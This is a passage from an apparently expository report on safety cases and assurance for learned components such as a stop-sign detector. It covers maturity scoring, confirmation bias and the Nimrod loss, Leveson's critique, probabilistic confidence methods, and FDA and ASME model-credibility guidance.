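| Next step | Weeks | Points | Effect on missed signs in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
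| Documentation, 2 to 3 | 3 | 1 | None |
| Monitoring, 0 to 1 | 4 | 1 | None at first, but may reveal them on the road |
| Uncertainty, 1 to 2 | 8 | 1 | None, but the approver learns how large the doubt is |
| Data, 2 to 3 | 30 | 1 | Probably fewer |

The easiest way to reach a score of 8 is to spend five weeks on documentation. Nobody has to lie, and the documents may improve, but the detector still misses as many signs in the rain as it did before.

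PCMM blocks this route because it gives no credit for documentation, and a required level for each element stops a team from offsetting a low score in one element with a high score in another. A team can still take shortcuts within an element. Level 3 for data requires enough UK frames in every important condition. The team can spend 30 weeks collecting frames of heavy rain, or it can persuade the reviewers that heavy rain isn't an important condition. The second option is fair only if the car stops driving in heavy rain.

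Capability maturity appraisals give mixed evidence on how often companies earn their levels through paperwork alone. Harter and colleagues found a smaller share of severe defects at higher levels, which would be surprising if the company had earned those levels that way, unless something else improved at the same time. But El Emam and colleagues suspected an internal assessor in the SPICE trials of favouring his own company. Neither study properly tested Goodhart's law by comparing companies that needed a level to win a contract with companies that didn't.

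### A conclusion fixed in advance

An author who knows that a safety case has to conclude "safe" can choose evidence to fit that conclusion. Suppose there are 20 possible checks on a detector, of which a good detector would pass 19 and a bad one 12. An author who needs ten supporting results can find them for either detector. An approver who sees only those ten passes can't tell whether the detector is good or bad.

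The author may be sincere. If he already believes the detector is safe, he is likely to stop looking for evidence once he has enough support, and to assume that a failed check was itself faulty. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

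### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design flaws that contributed to the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

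Regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, describes how the fatal hazard got through:

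1. BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the hot pipe as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. It left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 had both labels.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
3. The project team failed to read the reports carefully and signed off the work.
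4. QinetiQ signed it off too, without having read any of the reports.
5. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. He traced the failure partly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the work to completing paperwork.

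Some of the events also resemble the team improving its score without reducing the hazard. A manager who tracked only the number of open hazards would have seen it fall when the project team classified H73 as "Tolerable", although the pipe was as hot as before.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have challenged the assumption, but none of them helped draw up the safety case, and few knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave also warns that a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation can become self-fulfilling, because its top goal is the conclusion the author wants. He recommended the name "Risk Case" to direct attention to managing risk rather than assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the UK's Military Aviation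 Authority (MAA, 2014). Sujan and colleagues reached a similar view about healthcare. They think safety cases there might be most useful for setting out the risks rather than proving to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, studied safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, when many people were suggesting that the United States adopt them. She argued against this in a working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She later summarised her position in four arguments on an engineers' mailing list, in a thread named after a newspaper article, *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014).

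Leveson argues that confirmation bias leads people who write safety cases to look for support for their conclusion, and that reviewers who follow the writer's reasoning pick up the same bias. She concludes that without some way of combating it, safety cases will be less effective than prescriptive rules based on past experience. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, replied in a review that shares her paper's title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He accepts that the bias matters and says this is why the British and Australian systems depend on rigorous challenge by a regulator. On the mailing list, Leveson said that someone who has to follow a specific process doesn't select what to show the regulator. Peter Ladkin later asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't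 suffer badly from it.

Leveson's point is persuasive about the selection of evidence, because a rule that demands all 20 checks on the detector prevents the author from reporting only ten. Her argument is weaker about judgement, because somebody still has to interpret the results, and a prescribed hazard list would not have stopped the project team from calling H73 "Tolerable".

Leveson next argues that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument and analysis a company might choose, so regulators may accept arguments because they sound good. Tracy White, another member of the list, had argued earlier in the thread that companies would mostly rely on the same standards as before, but would also have to explain why those standards are sufficient for their project. That would make the regulator's task more familiar, though not necessarily easier. For a learned component, the regulator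 would still have to judge, for instance, whether a mean average precision of 0.90 is enough to satisfy SR1.

The third argument is about staffing. Leveson says Norway had about 100 highly qualified people overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. Wilkinson doesn't dispute the difference, and says regulators in Britain and Australia seem to have had higher status and pay than those in the US. This supports Leveson's view that a country can't just adopt the documents without also having a similar regulator.

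Leveson points out that few objective studies compare safety cases with other forms of regulation, and that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules. In her 2011 paper, she made the stronger claim that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that North Sea data don't support it. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the industry there adopted safety cases, so they can't show how accident rates changed. He also cites a 2003 literature review of perceived benefits, which found good support for better hazard identification and mixed views on safety culture. Perceived benefits are weaker evidence than accident rates.

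Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) favour safety cases. They reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Andrew Rae, then at York, took a similar position on the mailing list. He saw no reason why properly made safety cases should be worse than prescription, but he wasn't convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently made them properly.

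Leveson is right about the resources and that the benefits are unproven. She prefers rules based on past experience, but these need a long record of similar products, so they are less available for the stop-sign detector than for an aircraft. Where such rules exist, as they do for keeping training and test data apart, a manager can require both the rules and a safety case.

### Assessors who look for trouble

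An independent assessor has less reason to want a particular conclusion, but formal independence does not guarantee a thorough assessment. QinetiQ was formally independent, as were many of the railway auditors discussed at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that audits tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military audits. An assessor under UL 4600 mainly checks coverage and traceability, so could make the same mistake.

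Independence is therefore not enough on its own. The safety manager could also ask assessors to state which evidence they read, choose their own samples and report the strongest objection they found. She should not outsource writing the safety case to gain independence, because insiders know how people use the system. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own cases, with a major role for front-line staff. He also endorsed the York engineer Tim Kelly's warning that a project needs people skilled in challenging the case as well.

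### Writing down the doubts

Recording defeaters makes objections part of the safety case. Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at the Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole argument this way. Confidence in a claim grows as the author removes reasons to doubt it, and further support that removes no doubt adds nothing. For the claim that the detector meets SR1, three types of defeater could look like this:

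| Defeater | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim may be false | The detector misses signs half hidden by trees | Good results on such signs |
| Undermining: the evidence may be unsound | Training and test frames show the same signs | A new split by location and a repeat of the test |
| Undercutting: the reasoning may fail | Results from dry German roads may not hold on wet UK roads | Results from wet UK roads |

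This counteracts the search for support, because ten more passes on dry roads would remove none of the three doubts. Authors can still weaken the method by listing only doubts they know they can remove. If approval depended on the number of defeaters removed, Goodhart's law would apply again, and authors would start with the defeaters that are easiest to remove. Other people should therefore write some of them, preferably including an engineer who has driven the test cars.

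The Nimrod safety case also shows that recording a doubt has no effect if nobody reads it. The label "Open" on hazard H73 was in effect an unresolved defeater. The summary that the approver signs should list every unresolved defeater, and someone who didn't write the case should check any that the team has reclassified.

These methods are supported more by reasoning than by evidence. In 2014 Rae proposed experiments to test whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and how much worse reviewers perform after being led to expect a safe system. The trial on one detector could test both questions by telling half of the reviewers that the car has already driven safely for a year.

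### Publication and liability

Publishing a safety case lets people without a stake in the approval look for faults. Greenwell and colleagues could count doubtful inferences in three safety cases because the cases were public. Readers can also see the possible weakness with the construction worker in SMIRK's published figures. These examples show that outsiders find possible faults, but not that companies then fix them. Leveson notes that many design details are proprietary, so companies will resist full publication. A company could publish its claims, test methods, failure rates and unresolved defeaters while keeping the network's design secret.

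Liability gives people a reason not to deceive an approver. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The report described an event, and prosecutors could compare it with a video. A statement that a risk is "tolerable" is a judgement, and proving that its author knew it was wrong is much harder. Liability therefore works better against concealment, such as hiding the number of open hazards, than against confirmation bias. It can also make records worse, as it did when SMIRK's partners were reluctant to put their names to the work.

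### Frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now face laws that rely on such documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Like other forms of liability, it may therefore not apply to a sincere author with a strong bias.

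In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for making safety cases a condition for continuing frontier training runs. The method is still unsettled for frontier AI systems, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about it "nascent". Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check the authenticity of the evidence, and that a registry keep the verified versions so that oversight organisations can trace changes. The registry, so far only a proposal, would make it harder to weaken a claim unnoticed between versions.

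People writing a safety case for continuing a training run would be under especially strong pressure to argue that it is safe to continue, because they will know that a pause may leave expensive computers idle and let competitors catch up. The company could reduce this pressure by agreeing with an outside assessor, before the run starts, on which test results would stop it and who could allow it to resume.

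## Putting numbers on confidence in an argument

After a safety case lists its unresolved defeaters, the manager must still decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough. A graded score would help, but a maturity score leaves out the reasons behind it. Researchers have therefore tried assigning a probability to each claim in a safety argument and calculating how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The manager could then see how strong the argument is and which claim weakens it most.

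Rushby (2017) gives a practical reason for quantifying confidence. The avionics standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software and only 26 for Level D, and he wants to know how much confidence a developer loses by meeting the shorter list.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one historical example for and one against using numbers to express confidence. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

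### Failure probability and confidence

Suppose the safety case claims that the detector overlooks at most one stop sign in 1,000, and the manager is 95% confident in this claim. One in 1,000 is a failure probability and describes the detector. The 95% reflects what she knows about the detector, so more testing can change it even if the detector stays the same.

If the claim is true, the fleet misses only the few signs that the company allowed for, but if it is false, perhaps because of a mistake in the labels, every car has the same problem at once.

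### Adding up the doubts

If a conclusion follows from n claims, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability of that is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, so

doubt in the conclusion ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where each d is 1 minus the confidence in a claim. Twenty claims at 99% therefore leave up to 20% doubt. If the claims are independent, the probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If they could only be false together, it would be 1%. The sum is a safe choice because it holds however the claims depend on each other. It does assume that the conclusion follows from them, so the author has to add any doubt about the reasoning as a further term.

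If a manager adds up the doubts about each claim, 95% confidence in a conclusion that rests on 20 claims requires an average doubt of only 0.25% per claim. Barrett and colleagues (2025) show how hard this is in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. One of their arguments concludes that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires the company to detect a new type of attack (48% confidence), update the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). The doubts add up to 115%, so this method guarantees no confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying the three confidence figures gives about 22%.

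### From doubt to a failure rate

The manager can also combine her confidence with the claimed failure probability. Suppose she has confidence 1 − x that the detector fails with probability at most y. In the worst case, it fails with probability y if the claim is true and always fails if the claim is false. Her expected failure probability is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, this is about 0.0101, a hundred times the claimed rate. Lowering the claimed rate tenfold, to y = 0.00001, barely changes the result, but reducing the doubt tenfold, to x = 0.001, lowers it to about 0.0011.

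This is a serious obstacle to very low targets. To support an expected failure probability of one in a billion with this bound alone, the manager would need less than one chance in a billion that the claim is wrong. No review of a safety case can justify that much confidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider uncertainty and expert judgment inevitable in claims about software.

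The worst case is often too pessimistic, because testing would quickly reveal a detector that always failed. Suppose the manager is also 99.9% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.01. The worst case is now 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.009 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.0012. The second claim is much weaker than the first, but it cuts the bound by almost nine-tenths because she is more confident in it. A team with a very low target failure probability should therefore support a modest claim extremely well, in addition to the ambitious one.

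### Bayesian networks

Adding up the doubts about individual claims ignores how the claims depend on each other. A Bayesian network represents these dependencies in a diagram, where each node is an uncertain statement and arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst gives each node a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes, and software calculates the other probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network for a program that has passed its tests. The specification is correct with probability 99%. If it is correct, the program is correct with probability 99%, and so is the test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, with probability 95%. If the specification is wrong, these figures drop to 50% and 2%. The last table gives the probability of passing:

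| | Correct oracle | Faulty oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect program | 5% | 30% |

With these inputs, an incorrect program passes 14% of the time. If the faults in the program and the oracle were independent, it would pass only 6.5% of the time. The difference arises because a bad specification can spoil both. (Bloomfield and Rushby print 33% for this case, which can't be right, since no entry for an incorrect program is above 30%.)

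The people who label the detector's test frames act as its test oracle. If their instructions omit temporary signs, and the training frames were labelled under the same instructions, the detector may learn to ignore temporary signs and still pass its tests. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation doesn't normally show this shared cause, so somebody who understands the project has to build the network. The probability tables also grow quickly, and a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in their example were "plucked from the air".

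### Belief functions

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by letting an assessor leave some of her belief uncommitted. For example, she might assign 0.7 to "the detector meets SR1" and 0.1 to "it doesn't", and leave the remaining 0.2 uncommitted. Her belief in the claim is 0.7, and its plausibility, the most that the evidence allows, is 0.9.

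Dempster's rule combines two such assessments. Suppose a second assessor assigns 0.6 for the claim, 0.2 against it and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The rule multiplies every pair of assignments, discards the contradictory pairs, which here account for 0.2 of the total, and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The result is 0.85 for the claim, 0.10 against it and 0.05 uncommitted.

Belief has risen from 0.7 to 0.85 because the rule treats the two assessments as independent evidence. If both assessors had relied only on the same test report, the rise would be unjustified. Theorists have proposed many alternative rules, and the choice of rule can change the result. Bloomfield and Rushby also object that these methods are meant to judge an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

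### Assurance 2.0

In Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, Assurance 2.0, assessors do these jobs in sequence. They first check that each conclusion follows from the claims beneath it, together with a "side claim" that states the conditions under which the reasoning holds. They then resolve every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible, and assign probabilities only after that.

The two researchers used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences. In a 2024 presentation for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield still listed the sum of doubts as a way to explore trade-offs rather than deliver a verdict. They have since stopped recommending either calculation for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low, largely regardless of the argument's structure. The new method chooses a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. For three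 claims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results are:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold; dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All must hold; independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the previous ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional probabilities | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns | Average with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.87 |
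| Each supports the same conclusion; complete overlap | The highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Each supports the same conclusion; independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The choice of formula matters more than small changes in the inputs, and the formula has to match the claim. The weighted average is easy to misuse. Suppose the manager is 90% confident that the detector meets SR1 on dry roads, 95% at night and 80% in heavy rain, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 90.5%. But she can't be more than 80% confident that it meets SR1 in all three conditions, because that includes heavy rain. The average would be her confidence only if the car were to face just one of the conditions, with the weights as their probabilities.

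Side claims cause a different problem, because multiplying by the confidence in them can make the result too low. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get just under 90%, which is less than testing gave on its own. But if the side claim is false, the test results still give 95% confidence. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

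### Numbers for a learned component

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies such calculations to a stop-sign detector. The target is 99.99% confidence that the detector misses a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases. In a test on 100,000 images, this allows fewer than 149 misses if nothing else can go wrong.

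But the car may leave the detector's intended scope, for instance by crossing from Germany into France, or the authorities may redesign the signs. Nobody can test every situation outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. If p is its failure rate within the scope and q is the chance of being outside it, the overall failure rate is at most p(1 − q) + q. This has the same form as the conservative bound, with q in place of the doubt.

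They then add safeguards and errors one at a time. All the values are illustrative:

| Addition | Assumed value | Failure rate the test may show |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20% |
| Chance of being outside the scope | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Share of misses that the car detects while driving | 30% | 0.21% |
| Share of out-of-scope use that GPS detects | 49.5% | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels in the test data | 0.1% | 0.15% |

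The team can use the table to compare improvements. For example, halving the label errors would relax the test limit by 0.05 percentage points, as much as removing all out-of-scope use would have done in the second row. Kläs and colleagues also recommend general detectors of unfamiliar images, but don't count their benefit in the calculation. To measure how often such a detector works, a team would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which nobody has.

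The 99.99% confidence is harder to justify because it comes from statistics for the test results, while the chance of leaving the scope depends partly on expert judgement. If the manager is only 95% confident in the estimate of that chance, she can't claim 99.99% for the total. Under the conservative bound, the worst-case expected rate is 0.21% with 99.99% confidence in a rate of 0.2%, but rises to over 5% if the confidence drops to 95%.

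Dong and colleagues concentrate on the failure rate within the scope. They estimate how likely small changes to an input are to cause errors in each region of the input space, and combine this with how often inputs from that region occur in operation. This uses more of the robustness evidence than a yes-or-no certificate does, because it distinguishes a region with a few rare errors from one with many. Their argument template therefore has to include a justification for each step of the estimate.

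### The counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve methods. The work was done for NASA and was also published as a journal article in 2017. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one uses weighted averages. Most came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, changed the inputs, and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one that didn't suit the exercise.

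In one case, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them changed from good to very bad. The calculated support for the claim that the developers had dealt with all the hazards fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the support dropped to 0.08.

Other methods failed in different ways:

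- Confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.
- A network considered the frequency and severity of failures separately. It gave the same result for a system whose worst failures were its rarest as for one whose worst failures were its most common.
- A questionnaire about a hazard log asked whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two hopelessly incompetent engineers could earn a high score because there was plenty of information about their incompetence.

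Only two of the proposals reported a study with human participants. In one, 31 master's students assessed short arguments on a five-point scale. Their answers typically differed from the method's by about one point, which is about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers. But the researchers had used the same data to set up the method, and the students may not judge as experienced engineers do. The other study surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test the method.

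Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the inputs, which are figures for how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. They conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until strong evidence shows that the results are trustworthy.

### The replies

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Assurance 2.0 would reject most of the counterexamples before anyone calculated confidence. No assessor would accept a claim with very bad evidence as true, so the argument would fail the logical check. Their formula also properly lowers confidence in the conclusion when the hazard list is less likely to be complete. With 90% confidence in the other claims, confidence in the conclusion is 89.9% if the list is 99.9% likely to be complete, but 0.09% if it is only 0.1% likely to be complete.

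This answer works well for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. An assessor has to decide how much doubt a claim can carry and still be accepted as true, and the examples in Assurance 2.0 include claims at 80% confidence. If 19 claims are at 99% and one is at 80%, their equally weighted average is 98%, which almost hides the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby now suggest using the sum of doubts as a supplementary warning in such cases. Here the sum would indicate doubt of up to 39%.

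Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how authors divide claims. Two equally weighted claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten claims at 95% each, and all eleven claims have equal weight, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That may be true of a test campaign, but an author can divide a hazard without changing the evidence for any part. The better remedy is to make the ten new claims share the old one's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

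In a March revision, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still maintain that the counterexamples don't affect their method, but they recommend it only as an additional tool, with logic and the search for defeaters remaining the main criteria. This proposal is much more modest than the ones Graydon and Holloway examined, and more defensible. The 2025 report supports it with worked examples, not with a trial in which assessors used the method and had their answers checked. It also cites interviews and surveys in which few practitioners were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

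### Turning maturity levels into probabilities

Maturity levels are only ordered, so a maturity table can't show what probability each level should stand for. If a company skips the argument and converts levels directly into probabilities, the result depends on which conversion it chooses. Suppose one assessor takes levels 0 to 3 to mean 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% confidence, and a colleague takes them to mean 70%, 90%, 97% and 99%. Both choices look reasonable. If all four elements must be sound and are independent, the detector's levels of 2, 2, 1 and 0 give 36% confidence with the first set and 59% with the second.

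A maturity level also isn't a claim that could be true or false. Counting the detector's frames raised its level for data, but it turned out that too few frames contained heavy rain, which lowered confidence that the data cover British weather. A fixed conversion from level to confidence would have raised that confidence instead.

The conversion would be defensible only with calibration data. The company would have to attach a specific claim to each element, such as "the detector meets SR1 in heavy rain", record the element's level at approval, and later find out whether the claim was true. If level 3 is to mean 99%, about 99 in 100 claims at that level should prove correct. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 claims without an error to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% are correct. If the true figures for levels 3 and 2 are 99% and 95%, the company would need about 280 claims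 at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Such data would be hard to collect. A claim that nobody has disproved may still be false, so somebody has to investigate claims instead of waiting for accidents. Components that fail their assessment never reach the road, which leaves little field evidence about the lower levels. The results may not carry over from stop-sign detectors to sepsis models, or from one group of assessors to another. The levels would also become less reliable as measures if developers aimed for them (Goodhart's law).

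A company could begin with claims it can settle quickly. Before each test, assessors would write down how confident they are that, for example, the compressed model will score at least 0.90 or a second team will find fewer than 1% of the labels wrong. After a year, the company could check whether claims rated at 90% came true about nine times in ten. This would reveal overconfident assessors with fairly little effort. However, someone who predicts next month's test results well may still be poor at judging a failure that happens once in 100,000 signs.

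## Grading evidence by risk and placing the grades in an argument

A company that can't yet turn levels into probabilities can still check each level against a required one. But someone has to explain why an element needs level 3 when level 2 would cost much less. Engineers who simulate medical devices base the required level on risk, meaning how much a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

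### ASME V&V 40

The engineering society ASME published V&V 40 in 2018 for computer simulations that support decisions about medical devices. Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, describe it as the only technical standard for assessing the credibility of computer models in medicine. As an invented example, take a simulation of a pump that circulates a patient's blood during surgery and can damage red blood cells:

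1. Question of interest. The team states the question behind the decision: does the pump damage few enough cells during six hours of use?
2. Context of use. The team defines the model's role and scope. The simulation predicts the damage at every permitted speed, and a laboratory test with real blood checks one of those speeds.
3. Model risk. The team rates two things separately. The model's influence is how much it counts relative to the other evidence, and here it is medium because of the laboratory test. The consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, and here it is high.
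4. Credibility goals. The standard divides the evidence into thirteen credibility factors, which cover software quality, numerical error, the form and inputs of the model, the experiments used for comparison, and how relevant those experiments are to the context of use. Each factor has its own levels of rigour. For the number of test samples, they might run from one pump, through several, to enough for statistical analysis. The team sets a goal for each factor, and a higher risk calls for higher goals.
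5. Evidence. The team does the work and compares it with the goals.
6. Judgement. The team decides whether the model is credible enough for this context of use. If it isn't, the team can collect more evidence, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

If the company later wants to implant the same pump for years, the consequences of a wrong answer become more serious, and the old evidence may no longer be enough even though the simulation hasn't changed.

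Setting the goals first stops a team from declaring that whatever it managed to do was enough. But it also lets the people grading the evidence know which grade the project needs, which PCMM's designers wanted to avoid. A company could have one group set the goals and another grade the evidence.

The two risk ratings are also ordered levels, so combining them causes the same problem as combining maturity levels. High influence with low consequence and low influence with high consequence might both be rated "medium", although nothing shows that they need equally good evidence.

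### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the first three steps of V&V 40 for AI models in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance applies to models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers trials, manufacturing and monitoring after release, but not drug discovery. The FDA says the guidance draws on experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016.

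The draft works through the first three steps for two hypothetical drugs:

| Step | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question of interest | Which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the specified volume? |
| 2. Context of use | The model alone decides, from baseline characteristics and laboratory values | The model checks images of every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
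| 3. Model risk | High influence, high consequence: high risk | Low influence, high consequence: medium risk |

In the remaining steps, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility (step 4), carries out the plan (step 5), documents the results and any deviations (step 6), and decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use (step 7). The FDA's examples stop after step 3, but the later steps for Drug A are easy to imagine.

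Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 500 of the participants it sends home will have the reaction. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 1,500 participants whom the model classifies as low-risk, none of whom had the reaction. Under the draft, test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, so participants from the training data don't count. Trials of a drug still in development may not have had that many participants.

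The FDA lists five options for a model that falls short at step 7. The company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, do more rigorous work or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. For Drug A, a doctor could also examine each participant before discharge, but this would hardly reduce the model's influence if the doctor nearly always agrees with it. To address this, the draft asks the company to test the performance of the person and the model together whenever a person is involved.

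The rating for Drug B is less convincing for scattered faults than for faults that affect a whole batch. If a machine fault underfills a whole batch, the staff will detect it in their sample. But if only ten of 10,000 vials are underfilled and the staff measure 50, the chance that their sample includes any of the ten is about 5%. For scattered faults, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on the model, and the model's influence is high. A company should rate the influence separately for each kind of error.

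### Status at the end of 2026

FDA had not finalized the draft by late 2026, and no final version appears in its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists new drug guidances from January to 20 October 2026. Even a final version would only make recommendations, because FDA guidance is generally not binding. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, says it is unclear who now leads and governs the agency-wide AI work.

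The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten short principles in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for a well-defined context of use, validation in proportion to the model's risk, tests of the complete system including the people who use it, and periodic re-evaluation. The principles share the draft's basic approach but don't explain how to rate a risk or how much validation each rating requires. In *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, Bleifer (2026) notes that the principles are not formal guidance, but they signal what both regulators may issue later.

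ICH M15, an international guideline on modelling in drug development, is further along; the FDA listed it as final in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) says that the guideline expressly covers machine-learning models and that companies are expected to describe the limitations of their training data.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations for medical devices is meant for models built from first principles, such as the laws of fluid flow, and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. The 2025 draft refers to it for more information on rating the consequence of a decision.

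### Why meeting the goals should be enough

V&V 40 uses ordered levels, as maturity scores do, with one row for each factor and a required level in each row. It also starts with a stated question and context and ends with a judgement of adequacy, as a structured argument does.

The FDA's draft keeps the parts that resemble an argument but drops the levels. Step 4 lists many things to describe, such as where the data came from, how the team labelled them and how it kept test data separate. The effort should be "commensurate" with the risk, so the agency may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models, and for everything on the list and more about high-risk ones. The draft doesn't specify what a medium-risk model needs, so the company has to settle that with the agency, preferably before it starts work. This flexibility suits a field with very different models, but two review teams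 could easily ask for different things.

Neither scheme explains why a model that meets its goals is good enough. Suppose the blood pump's simulation meets all thirteen goals. To conclude that it reliably answers the question of interest, the team must assume that the thirteen factors cover every important way it could mislead them, and that each goal is high enough for the risk. But reviewers have no separate statement of these assumptions to challenge. Holloway and Graydon found a similar gap in the avionics standard DO-178C.

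### Proposals for learned predictors

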